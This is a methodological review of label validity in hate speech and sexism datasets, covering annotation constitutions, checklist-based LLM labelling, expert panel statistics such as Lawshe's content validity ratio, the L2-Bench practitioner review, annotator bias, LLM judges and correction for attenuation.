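Language models followed the document more closely than human annotators did. When judging whether a user intended a non-violent crime, three human annotators failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models reading the same constitution. Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, therefore propose that models do the labelling while people write the rules. This would help when annotators forget or reject a rule, but not when the rule is missing. The long constitution for hate speech,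 for example, still had no ruling on genocide denial.

More rules can create new conflicts. The researchers tested several models on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and found 191 remaining disagreements among the three strongest. In most of the disagreements they checked by hand, each model relied on a different provision of the same constitution. In more than 20 cases, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use.

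Replacing a one-paragraph definition with a constitution reduced disagreement between models on WildChat, in one comparison by a factor of 57. Under the harassment constitution, the labeller should flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and as few as 16 conversations met that standard. A stricter definition leaves fewer positive labels to disagree about, so some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer conversations rather than from a clearer definition.

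Departures from a definition can also show up in models trained on the labels. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) lists what the definition for each of six hate speech datasets includes, excludes or leaves unmentioned. Two of the six definitions leave open whether a historically dominant group can be a target, and therefore whether "white men are trash" is hate speech. The researchers then trained models on each dataset and tested them on an expanded version of HateCheck, whose labels they adjusted to fit each definition.

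Models often failed on content that their dataset's definition covers. The definition for the Davidson dataset includes incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults to a group, but models trained on it did well only on incitement to violence. Models trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a large collection of social media comments, missed much of the hate against the groups its definition names.

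These failures don't prove that annotators broke the rules. Only 5.8% of the Davidson dataset is labelled as hate speech, so models trained on it may have seen too few examples of some types. The fault could lie in the labels, the choice of posts or the training, and Khurana and colleagues recommend searching the training data for relevant examples to find out which. In each case, someone choosing a dataset would find the definition in its paper a poor guide to what a model will learn from the labels.

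### Splitting a definition into questions

Asking about each part of a definition separately might reveal which part an annotator applied, which a single verdict may conceal. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles et al., 2026) replaces the question "is this hate speech?" with ten yes-or-no questions, including whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people, threatens harm, or endorses a hateful message instead of quoting it. A language model answers each question in a separate call so that one answer cannot influence another. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no branches, then learns from a dataset's labels which combinations of answers count as hate.

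The checklist usually beat asking the model directly. With a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the score rose from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck and from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. The score is the chance that the system ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, the checklist had two advantages that the direct prompt lacked, because its prompts contained explanations and examples and its decision tree was trained on labelled data.

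The checklist had mixed results on unfamiliar datasets compared with models fully trained on labelled data. Full training did better for all eight language models when the training data came from Measuring Hate Speech. The checklist did better for five of the eight with HateXplain, and for three with posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

The decision trees relied mainly on dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. Whether the text targets a protected group made little difference, although most definitions treat this as essential. Girón and colleagues suggest that the question is redundant because dehumanising language almost always targets a group. But the same result would appear if annotators had labelled severe abuse as hate regardless of its target. Checking the labels on threats and insults with no protected target could separate these explanations. If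 annotators mostly labelled those as hate, they were not following the definition.

When the checklist and a label conflict, Girón and colleagues tend to treat the label as wrong. One post in Measuring Hate Speech uses a racial slur and calls the people it refers to dirty, but is labelled "not hate". They consider this a clear annotation error. The post could also be banter by a member of the group, which annotators may have recognised but the checklist did not capture. A checklist can show where two judgements differ, but someone still has to decide which is right.

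In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) used separate questions to test a definition before the final labels were set. The task was to sort sentences from commercial documents by the reason they give for buying something: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. Experts wrote three yes-or-no criteria for each category, and five language models applied all nine to 4,699 sentences, mostly in French.

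The models disagreed mostly on a few criteria. When at least one model labeled a sentence as expressing a mandatory requirement, all five agreed only 20% of the time, and 38% of cases were three-to-two splits. For perceived quality, the five agreed 45% of the time. The difference makes sense, since documents often signal quality with words like "premium", whereas the criterion for requirements did not specify whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required, an ambiguity that better wording could fix.

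A second problem, which better wording would not fix, is that the categories overlap. Experts had designed them to be mutually exclusive, but 44.6% of the sentences that fitted any category fitted at least two. For example, a sentence about software that automates data processing and frees a team for strategic work can promise efficiency, a more pleasant job and fewer compliance errors. Annotators might agree that it promises all three and still choose different labels, because nobody had told them which reason takes priority. They need a rule for breaking ties or permission to give several labels.

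The 44.6% is a generous count, because one "yes" from one model was enough to place a sentence in a category. Rair and colleagues report that the main patterns of overlap also held under stricter thresholds. Five procurement experts also sorted 389 of the sentences into categories. They split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the relevant sentences, and the models also found the most overlap there. This match could easily be luck, since there were only three boundaries to compare, and the order of the other two was reversed. The experts did not answer the nine questions, so the study does not show that people find the same criteria unstable.

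### Relabelling the same texts under rival definitions

None of these studies had people label the same hateful and borderline texts under competing detailed definitions. Röttger and colleagues gave different groups of annotators the same 200 posts, but they varied how much guidance each group received, not which view of hate speech the guidance contained. The HarmBench study compared competing definitions, but it had one language model apply them instead of people, and probably few of its texts were hateful.

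A better experiment would mix posts on which two definitions conflict, such as attacks on men, police officers or political parties, with posts on which the definitions agree. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to four groups, two for each definition. Differences between groups that share a definition show how much labels vary for other reasons. If those groups differ on 10% of posts and groups with different definitions differ on 11%, the wording has almost no effect. If the second figure is 30%, the wording has a large effect.

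Which labels change matters as much as how many. Annotators who follow a definition that excludes men as targets should label attacks on men "not hate", annotators who follow the rival definition should not, and the two groups should agree about most other posts. If both groups label attacks on men the same way, they are using their own idea of hate speech instead of the codebook's. Asking them to judge each criterion separately would show whether they misunderstood a rule or ignored it.

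Researchers could then score existing models against both sets of labels. The scores would probably change, but if the models' ranking also changed, anyone using the benchmark to choose a model would also be choosing a definition of hate speech.

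## Do expert annotators make the labels valid?

Papers often cite annotators' expertise as a reason to trust the labels, but the strength of that reason depends on what the experts did. Some experts judge whether the definition and codebook cover the construct, while others label the texts or review labels that someone else produced.

Experts provide evidence of content validity only when they judge the definition and codebook, because only that task requires them to consider what the benchmark leaves out. A specialist in antisemitism might label every post correctly under a codebook that never mentions conspiracy theories, and the dataset would still miss a major form of antisemitism. An expert who reviews finished labels tests face validity, which can't reveal a type of hate missing from the collected posts.

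Annotators sometimes notice gaps in the guidelines too. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators asked for more detail after each round, and the team revised the guidelines. But if a paper reports only that experts labelled the posts, readers can't tell whether anyone looked for gaps.

Auditors can also confuse these jobs, which may help explain why Li and colleagues graded face validity inconsistently. For instance, they gave a dataset of tweets about solidarity a Yes because social scientists had helped refine and adjudicate it.

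The same paper proposes a more demanding way to inspect finished scores. Independent experts receive texts that the field agrees are high, low or borderline on the construct, then judge whether the measure ranks the texts plausibly and which cues seem to drive the ranking. Asking about cues is useful because it might expose a measure that responds to slurs rather than to the construct.

One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had tested the codebook itself. People who knew the relevant theories rated each label for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory. These ratings are evidence of content validity, but they do not show whether the list of labels is complete.

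### Counting a panel's votes

In 1975 Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarise a panel's view of a test's content. Each panellist rates every item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio for an item is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of panellists and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If 8 of 10 panellists call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5, or 0.6.

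A content validity ratio of 0.6, or eight votes out of ten, falls just short of the usual cut-off for a panel of that size. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculated how many votes an item needs by treating each vote as a coin toss and requiring a result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. Ten coin tosses produce eight or more heads about 5.5% of the time and nine or more about 1.1% of the time, so the item needs nine votes.

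| Panel size | Votes needed | Share of panel | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 13 | 10 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.30 |

The threshold falls as the panel grows, so with a panel of 40, an item can pass even if 14 experts consider it inessential. Passing shows that the votes were probably not random, which is much weaker than showing that experts agree. The coin toss is also a debatable model of chance, because panellists have three options. If chance meant picking among the three at random, seven "essential" votes out of ten would be enough to pass. Ayre and Scally acknowledge the third option but count only "essential" and "not essential".

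A hate speech team could easily use this method. Melis and colleagues divided hate speech definitions into 14 elements, so a panel of ten would cast only 140 votes. A split over whether to include attacks on men, for example, would show users that experts dispute that part of the definition. The team should also ask what is missing, because the ratio covers only items on the list.

### The practitioners who reviewed L2-Bench

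*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that had a large expert review. The benchmark tests how well language models design learning materials and activities for English learners. In one task, a teacher asks for a 45-minute lesson for teenagers based on a text about AI in music. A rubric lists what a good answer should include, and each criterion is marked pass or fail. The 1,000 tasks cover 12 competencies, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback, which the team drew from five established frameworks for language teaching.

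In March 2026 the team recruited practitioners to review a sample of the tasks. It excluded 20 people for signs of careless rating or cheating, which left 221 from 45 countries. About 86% of them reported at least ten years in education. They gave 1,447 ratings to 474 tasks. On a five-point scale, they rated the authenticity of the tasks 4.42 on average (the target was 4.0) and the adequacy of the criteria 4.18 (the target was 3.5). Loyalty to the publisher, Oxford University Press, probably did not inflate the ratings, because its staff rated authenticity slightly lower (4.28) than practitioners from outside networks did (4.52).

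These ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble real work and that the criteria suit the tasks. The ratings are weaker evidence for the list of 12 competencies, which Edgell and colleagues also call validated, because practitioners rated one task at a time and the form had no question about whether a whole competency was missing.

Averages can also hide objections. If eight of ten raters give an item a 5 and two give it a 1, the average is 4.2, slightly above the benchmark's result for its criteria. But the item would fail Lawshe's test if each 5 counted as a vote for "essential".

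Only 60% of tasks received the planned three ratings, which left too few ratings to judge tasks individually. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and this accounted for 27% of the variance in authenticity ratings and 33% in criteria ratings. Edgell and colleagues treat the remaining variance as evidence that practitioners shared a sense of quality, but it could be mostly noise because their statistical model does not separate differences in quality between tasks from random error.

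The practitioners' judgments of the reference answers were less reassuring. In 1,402 blind comparisons, they preferred the benchmark's reference answer to one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 51.3% of the time, against a target of 70%. When they scored the reference answers, only 80.9% of the rubric's criteria were met. Experts had revised these answers from AI drafts, which may help explain why the practitioners had no clear preference.

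Practitioners agreed on 89.8% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.362. A panel can therefore approve a rubric even if its members can't apply it consistently.

### When experts do the labelling

Waseem compared expert and amateur labels for 6,909 tweets in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016). The experts were feminist and anti-racism activists, and the amateurs were workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. The amateurs were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech, and classifiers trained on the experts' labels performed better.

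The comparison shows that the choice of annotators affects both the labels and the models, but not that the activists were right. A classifier can do better with one set of labels because those labels are more consistent and therefore easier to learn. The activists differed from the crowdworkers in both knowledge and political commitments, and either difference could explain why the activists labelled fewer tweets as hate.

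Waseem also found that amateur labels were relatively good when the amateurs all agreed, and suggested saving experts for the disputed tweets. This saves money, but the experts never see the cases where every amateur made the same mistake, such as judging tweets by the slurs in them.

The solidarity dataset also combines expert and crowd labels. *Changes in European Solidarity Before and During COVID-19* (2021) uses tweets labelled for solidarity and anti-solidarity to study whether support for solidarity across Europe changed during the pandemic. BERT models trained on both sets of labels, with methods for getting more out of limited data, scored more than 25 points higher than training on the expert labels alone. The researchers then used a group of these models to label over 270,000 more tweets.

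An improvement of this size suggests a small set of expert labels may be less useful for training than a larger mixed set. But the extra training methods also contributed, so the 25 points do not measure the value of the crowd's labels. The improvement also does not show which group understood solidarity better. Any mistakes that experts and crowdworkers shared could have spread to the automatic labels and affected the main finding, that both solidarity and anti-solidarity rose around events such as the first lockdowns. A constant error would distort the level of solidarity more than the trend, but an error that became more common during lockdowns could create a false trend.

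### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Annotators' beliefs affect their labels, and those beliefs are hard to infer from a job title. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two studies of how people rate toxic posts. One emphasised a broad range of annotators and the other a broad range of posts, some of them vulgar. In both, people who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. In the study with more varied posts, people who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated anti-Black posts as more offensive. The pattern was similar when people rated how racist the posts were.

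In a prescriptive dataset whose codebook counts attacks on Black people as hate, an annotator who overlooks them because of racist beliefs is making an error. Teams could measure annotators' racist beliefs instead of assuming that experts have none.

Expertise may not remove annotators' biases. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites earlier research in which experts and crowdworkers showed similar biases when labelling hate speech. It also cites evidence that women were more likely than men to label gender-related posts as sexist, and that people unfamiliar with African American English were more likely to label posts in that dialect as racist. For posts in that dialect, a fluent speaker without credentials might be a better annotator than an expert unfamiliar with it.

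Stereotypes about the target can also affect annotators' labels. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that novice annotators who saw a group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagreed less about such posts. The researchers expected experts to focus instead on groups stereotyped as cold and incompetent, because these are frequent targets. Hate speech datasets rarely include psychological measures of their annotators, so the researchers estimated stereotypes from language. This gave every annotator the same values, so they could not compare experts with different personal stereotypes.

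Some datasets correct statistically for strict and lenient annotators. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, annotators answer ten detailed questions about each comment and also judge whether it is hate speech. The scale built from their answers adjusts for each annotator's severity. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses 44,813 annotation records from this corpus to study which textual cues are associated with higher ratings among white annotators and annotators of colour. It interprets race-linked differences as different responses to these cues, not as fixed traits of racial groups. A severity adjustment cannot fully correct such differences. If one annotator reacts mainly to slurs and another to coded insults, raising or lowering all of one person's scores will not make them rank the posts the same way.

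### Five reasons for a bad label

Annotators' beliefs are only one reason for a bad label, and experts help with some problems more than others. Harvey and colleagues used a literature review and interviews to identify five sources of bad labels. All ten interviewees had labelled data, and nine had also managed annotators. The table gives the study's definitions and remedies, and adds what hiring experts would probably change.

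| Source | What goes wrong | Suggested remedies | Probable effect of hiring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator does not follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback or remove annotators | Fewer misunderstandings, but experts also get tired |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | Improve the instructions or categories | Experts may fill the gap from habit and hide it |
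| Impossibility | The data do not contain enough information | Process the data differently or remove items | Helps only if the expert knows the missing background |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or categories | The labels reflect the experts' values instead |
| Identity | The annotator is outside the intended population | Remove unsuitable annotators | Helps if the team wants expert judgements, otherwise harms |

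One interviewee's project shows why the intended population matters. Crowdworkers rated how clear websites' terms of service were. Lawyers would understand the terms better, so they would be poor judges of whether ordinary customers could follow them.

Harvey and colleagues want teams to find the source of a problem before trying to fix it. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which managers treated all low agreement as error, rejected large amounts of work and refused to pay for it. If the instructions were vague, replacing the workers would not have helped. An option to mark an item as impossible to label would help a team distinguish vague instructions from missing information.

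Seven of the ten interviewees said that constraints such as cost and time kept them from regularly using expert annotators, whom they saw as the gold standard. A cheaper approach is to have experts label a small sample and compare other annotators' labels with theirs. Two interviewees warned that this works only if the sample represents the whole concept. If the sample contains no politely worded hate speech, an annotator who always misses that kind can still get a perfect score.

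Face validity checks are common but hard for outsiders to use. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees did not publish theirs, so others can't tell how many labels they read or what they found. In a rare exception, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke described in 2025 finding problems in a crowdsourced collection of tweets in African American English and standard American English, and deciding not to use it. Harvey and colleagues propose public repositories where people could share such checks and report bad labels.

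The interviews are better evidence of how problems arise than of how common they are, because all ten participants were researchers in North America and the team chose them partly through personal contacts. Several recognised that high agreement does not make labels correct, but still felt they needed it to convince outsiders. The need to convince outsiders may also explain why papers mention expert annotators so readily, since a credential is easy to report and reviewers are likely to accept it.

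### What credentials can show

Credentials are useful evidence of relevant knowledge. An expert on far-right movements may recognise a number that neo-Nazis use as a code, and a linguist may know that a word is harmless in a particular dialect. But the credential has to fit the task, and a doctorate in computational linguistics is little help in recognising anti-Roma slurs. Credentials are also not evidence that an expert followed the codebook instead of their own idea of the construct.

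People with the same training can also misread a definition in the same way. Five lawyers might label a post as hate only if it incites violence, because that is the rule in their country's criminal law, even though the codebook also includes insults. They would agree closely with one another but miss hateful insults that don't incite violence.

Adding experts helps only when they make different mistakes. Suppose five lawyers each label 80% of posts correctly and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote will be right only 80% of the time, no matter how many such experts the team adds. Someone with a different background might be more useful than a sixth lawyer, because their disagreement would at least show the team which posts to discuss.

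### Language models as annotators

Language models are now a cheap alternative to both experts and crowdworkers. L2-Bench uses one to score answers, at about $0.003 per task. Harvey and colleagues interviewed researchers about AI annotators, and two said they tended to make fewer errors than people, but that the errors were harder to explain. Five interviewees were unsure how far good practice for human annotation applies to AI.

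L2-Bench compares its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, directly with practitioners. The judge sees the task, the reference answer, a model's answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer passes. The main text reports a kappa of 0.746 between this judge and the practitioners' majority verdict, but the detailed results list that figure for another candidate judge, DeepSeek V3.2, and 0.719 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either value would normally count as substantial agreement.

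The judge's agreement with the majority does not mean that it is more reliable than the practitioners, whose alpha was 0.362. Majority voting removes some individual mistakes, so the majority is easier to match than a single person. Edgell and colleagues also warn against comparing the two figures directly. The comparison also left out some of the hardest cases because it required at least 67% of the practitioners to agree on a criterion.

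When the researchers changed the prompt to ask the same judge for a critique before its verdict and added worked examples, kappa fell from 0.719 to 0.561. The simpler prompt was also more stable, producing the same verdicts on all 76 criteria in three runs, although stable verdicts can still be wrong.

A judge might also favour models from its own family. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on L2-Bench, with 85.5%, followed by GPT 5.4 with 84.1%. Edgell and colleagues checked their Claude judge against the DeepSeek judge and found a kappa of 0.764. But both judges scored answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the test could not show whether the Claude judge gives Claude models an advantage over GPT. A better test would have judges from several families score answers from all the leading models.

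These problems also affect models that label texts for a dataset. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which minor changes to a prompt produced dramatically different labels. A researcher could reach a different conclusion by choosing another prompt, whether by accident or on purpose. Baumann and others called this risk "LLM hacking" in 2025. People who work alongside a model may also adopt its labels, as Schroeder and colleagues found. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had struggled to stop crowdworkers from using language models without permission, so a dataset described as human-annotated may contain labels produced by a model.

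Models are best suited to applying a detailed written definition. In Berlin and Swanda's study, they did this more consistently than people did, and newer models may do it better still. But a model's answer cannot replace a person's if the dataset is meant to record what people find hateful.

### Testing what expertise adds

An experiment could separate the effects of credentials and training by giving the same posts and codebook to specialists, laypeople with several days of training, and laypeople with none. Another group of specialists would label the posts without a codebook. Researchers should also measure each annotator's relevant beliefs and ask everyone to label some posts again a month later.

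The correct answers should not come from any of these groups, or people would score higher just for agreeing with that group. Researchers could write some posts whose label is clear from the codebook. They could choose others that require background knowledge, such as posts containing coded slurs, and document what each slur means beforehand.

If trained laypeople match specialists on posts that can be labeled using the codebook alone but do worse on coded slurs, teams should train laypeople and send posts that may contain coded slurs to specialists. If specialists do better on both, they may be worth their higher cost. If specialists give nearly the same labels with and without the codebook, even where its definition differs from common usage, they are probably relying on their own idea of hate.

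Expert panels need a different test. Researchers could give one panel a complete codebook and another the same codebook without a major type of hate, such as dehumanisation, then ask both what is missing. If few panellists notice the gap, a panel's approval is poor evidence that a codebook is complete. Repeating the test with lawyers, social scientists and members of targeted groups would show whether they notice different omissions, and therefore whom a team should invite.

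## What counts as agreement with an outside measure?

Experts can read every post in a dataset and still share its builders' assumptions, so a harder test is to compare the labels with a measure that other people produced by a different method. Campbell and Fiske's principle is that agreement between two measures is stronger evidence the less they have in common. The table ranks four kinds of outside measure from least to most independent.

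| Outside measure | What it usually shares with the labels | What it takes to get |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset with a similar scheme | Definition, source of posts and type of annotator | A download and some computing time |
| A functional test suite | Definition, and ideas about where classifiers fail | People who can list likely failures and write cases for them |
| Fresh human ratings | The texts, and the method of judging them by reading | New annotators for every text |
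| An external instrument | The construct | A validated instrument, and often access to the people who wrote the texts |

New ratings generally rank above a test suite because they are a direct check on the labels, whereas a suite tests a classifier trained on those labels. But if a dataset's own team rates its posts again under the same codebook, those ratings are less independent than a test suite written by outsiders.

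### Another dataset or a test suite

The easiest check is to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on others. *PersonaHate* (2026) does this with synthetic hate speech. Its classifiers performed fairly well on four other datasets, and the paper takes this as a sign that its labels match several human annotation standards. However, one of the four datasets also consists of text from language models.

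Datasets written by people often resemble one another too. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) uses hate speech datasets in several languages. Most contain Twitter posts, and most define hate speech similarly, as attacks on people for a protected identity. If the annotators of two such datasets both treated every slur as hate, a classifier trained on one would do well on the other, and that result could be mistaken for evidence that both datasets measure hate speech correctly.

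Researchers also have to make the labels comparable first, and they do it in conflicting ways. *When Does Hate Transfer?* counts posts labelled merely "offensive" as not hateful, while *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), which combines sixteen datasets, counts them as hateful. Its researchers warn readers to keep this simplification in mind when comparing results across datasets.

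Good transfer can also mean that a classifier has learned the labellers' habits. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) describes classifiers trained on a language model's labels for themes such as self-esteem and self-control. The classifiers found most of the positive cases but also produced many false positives, which suggests that they had copied the model's labelling tendencies. The study concludes that transfer does not establish construct validity. Poor transfer is just as hard to interpret, since the two datasets may differ in definition, topic or style while each measures its own construct well.

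A test suite such as HateCheck is stronger evidence because its writers separate features that tend to occur together in collected posts. A classifier that has learned only to spot slurs will fail the cases where a slur is harmless. But a suite covers only the failures its writers thought of, and it can't show which labels in the training data caused a failure.

### Fresh ratings of the same texts

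New annotators can reveal problems that neither of those checks would find. To test a system that detects and explains hate speech, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, took 1,600 tweets from existing English, French and Greek datasets. They recruited 18 people connected with organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety, and three of these people labelled each tweet independently.

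The annotators' majority labels matched the original labels on 66% of the English tweets, 57% of the French and 72% of the Greek. A coin toss would match 50%. The figures rose only to 71%, 58% and 76% on tweets where all three annotators gave the same definite answer, so borderline tweets do not explain the mismatch with the original labels.

Much of the mismatch probably comes from definitions. Liartis and colleagues used the United Nations' definition, which covers attacks and derogatory language based on identity. The Greek dataset recorded offensive language in general, and the French one included aggressive posts that attacked no group. Many tweets labelled harmless in the English dataset clearly insulted a group. The original annotators may have followed their own instructions, but their labels are unreliable for measuring hate speech as the UN defines it. The match rates come from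 a sample chosen for balance and variety, so they are not estimates for the full datasets.

Fresh raters also disagree with one another, so a comparison needs a baseline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides one by having its three authors code texts that experts had already labelled for earlier studies. For each text, they counted how often the original label differed from each of theirs and how often their own labels differed from one another. The original labels differed from the authors' labels no more often than the authors' labels differed from one another. If new coders disagree with one another on 20% of texts, a 20% mismatch with the old labels isn't evidence that the old labels are worse.

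Even if the two sets of labels matched perfectly, they could share the same errors, because both come from people reading the same words. If a text misleads readers about what its author thinks, new readers will probably be misled in the same way as the original ones.

### Psychological scales for sexism

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Call me sexist, but*, took their standard from outside NLP, using the scales with which psychologists measure sexist attitudes. A scale is a list of statements, such as "Men are better leaders than women." People say how much they agree with each one, and their answers add up to a score. Samory and colleagues gathered 941 statements from 29 scales of sexism and related attitudes, published between 1936 and 2015. They dropped 105 that were too specific to a country, culture or reader, or too sexual, and 72 near-duplicates. Of the 764 left, 536 express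 sexism and 228 reject it.

Five crowdworkers labelled each statement, and their majority label matched the scale's for 743 of the 764 statements (97.25%). Most of the 21 exceptions concerned sexism against men or "benevolent" sexism, which flatters women while treating them as weak. The match is impressive, but it was easier to achieve because psychologists write scale items to be clear and because the workers had first passed a test on a codebook derived from some of the same scales.

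The codebook divides sexist opinions into four types:

- Behavioural expectations: rules about how women or men ought to behave
- Stereotypes and comparisons: claims about how the sexes differ
- Endorsements of inequality: admitting that inequality exists and defending it
- Denying inequality and rejecting feminism

Crowdworkers could recognise sexism more easily than they could say which type it was. When they sorted 91 sexist statements into these types, at least three of the five workers agreed on 78, and their choice matched the researchers' on 63. The match rate was 92% and 100% for the first two types, but only about 43% and 53% for the last two.

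Scale items don't contain abusive language, so Samory and colleagues added a separate judgement about phrasing. It distinguishes insults that target someone's sex from general rudeness and from civil language. A message counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

They then relabelled tweets from two well-known datasets. Waseem and Hovy had collected "hostile" sexist tweets in 2016, and Jha and Mamidi had added "benevolent" ones in 2017.

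| Tweets | Relabelled | Sexist under the new codebook | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Benevolent" sexism | 678 | 183 | 27% |
| "Hostile" sexism | 678 | 278 | 41% |
| Previously labelled not sexist | 678 | 8 | 1% |
| Tweets containing "call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 | 60% |

About a third of the tweets in the two sexism datasets counted as sexist, and almost none of the supposedly harmless tweets did. Some tweets labeled "hostile" were vicious but not sexist, including one that wished a woman on television would be run over by a bus. Where tweets contained the words "call me sexist, but", the researchers deleted them before showing the tweets to workers, because a pilot had shown that the phrase made people expect sexism.

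The new labels may also be wrong. A tweet needed three votes out of five to count as sexist, and workers could say they were unable to tell without context, so ambiguous tweets tended to be labelled "not sexist". The earlier teams also used different definitions, but their labels clearly do not measure sexism as these scales describe it.

The original labels may have captured a tweet's topic rather than its sexism. A simple rule that labels a tweet sexist if it contains any word that is gendered by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress", scored 73% macro-F1 against them, largely because the sexist and non-sexist tweets were about different topics. Samory and colleagues also had crowdworkers edit sexist messages just enough to remove the sexism. A simple word-based classifier scored about 90% F1 on ordinary tweets from these datasets, but below 70% when the edited messages replaced the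 ordinary non-sexist ones.

The scale statements also served as test data. A classifier trained on the original labels scored 42% on them, when guessing would give about 50%. The best classifier trained on the new labels scored 63%, and its training data included some scale statements as well as tweets and edited messages. These low scores reflect differences in style and difficulty as well as any fault in the labels. The scale statements are written in formal prose, very unlike tweets, and even a classifier trained entirely on other scale statements scored only 72%.

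The study's main limit is that scales measure people's attitudes, not messages. Psychologists validate a scale by checking whether people's total scores behave as a measure of sexism should. That doesn't prove each statement on the scale would be sexist as a tweet, since the writer might be quoting or mocking it. Someone with a low score can also still post a sexist joke. Samory and colleagues borrowed the scales' statements and categories but didn't give the scales to anyone. To use them fully as instruments, they would have had to ask the people who wrote the tweets to fill them in, then check whether those with higher scores wrote more of the tweets labelled sexist.

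### How unreliable measures hide agreement

Suppose someone ran that study and found a correlation of 0.53 between the labels and the scale. Whether this is disappointing depends on how reliable the two measures are, because random error weakens any correlation. Under the usual assumptions,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the other measure)

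If the true correlation is 0.8 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.55 × 0.8), or about 0.53. Labels that track sexism rather well could therefore still show a mediocre correlation with the outside measure.

The formula also limits the correlation a system can expect when labels are noisy. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for judging and correcting translations involving Indian languages, includes one group of items with a label reliability of 0.534. Even a system that judged these translations perfectly could expect a correlation of only √0.534, or 0.731. The systems tested reached 0.234, so noisy labels explain only part of the low correlation.

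The reliability in the formula must be that of the final label. Agreement statistics usually describe individual annotators, and combining several people's judgements cancels some of their errors. If one annotator's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.4) / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 0.67. Using 0.4 would overstate how much of the shortfall is due to noise and make the labels look better than they are.

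Researchers can estimate the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this correction to language model judges and notes that it assumes independent errors and leaves wide uncertainty when reliabilities are low. The correction can also produce impossible values. *Measured or Real?* (2026) correlates two scores for a classifier's training images within each of 100 image categories, and the corrected correlation is above 1 or below −1 in 70 of them. A standard approach treats the reliabilities as known when researchers have only estimated them, so *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) offers a more cautious method for small samples.

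When two measures are similar, the assumption most likely to fail is that their errors are independent. If dataset annotators and outside raters both overreact to slurs, their shared error raises the correlation, whereas independent errors would lower it. Correcting for noise would then further inflate a correlation that was already too high.

### Repeatable labels that miss the writers' own answers

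Language models can repeat their labels almost exactly, which makes it easy to mistake reliability for validity. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested such labels against the writers' self-reports. When the European Commission consulted the public on what became its AI Act, 348 respondents both submitted a text and answered survey questions about AI safety, rights and explainability. The large language model Qwen3.5 scored every text from 0 to 5 for concern about each topic, in five separate runs.

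The model's scores agreed almost perfectly across runs, with intraclass correlations (a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.994. But they barely correlated with the same respondents' survey answers: 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. The score for rights correlated almost as strongly with the survey answers on explainability (0.162) as with those on rights, so it hardly distinguished the two.

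Random error is a poor explanation for results this low. If the true correlation were 0.8, the survey's reliability would have to be about 0.05 to produce an observed correlation of 0.176. Survey responses may have varied too little, for instance if many respondents chose the top of the scale, but they are unlikely to have been almost pure noise.

A more plausible explanation is that the questions differed. The prompt told the model to judge whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned respondents were. An organisation can write at length about a risk because the law requires it to, or mention a risk only once despite being very concerned about it. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina tried a second prompt, with worked examples, that told the model to predict the survey answers. The correlations then ranged from 0.046 to 0.163, so the new prompt did not solve the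 problem.

The gap also varied by type of organisation. Business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, by 1.0 on a standardised scale, while public authorities expressed less, by 0.7. The texts may reflect what each kind of organisation wanted the Commission to hear. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, since wording and social pressure affect survey answers as well. For a study of lobbying, the text scores might be the better measure. But the results rule out using one measure as a substitute for the other.

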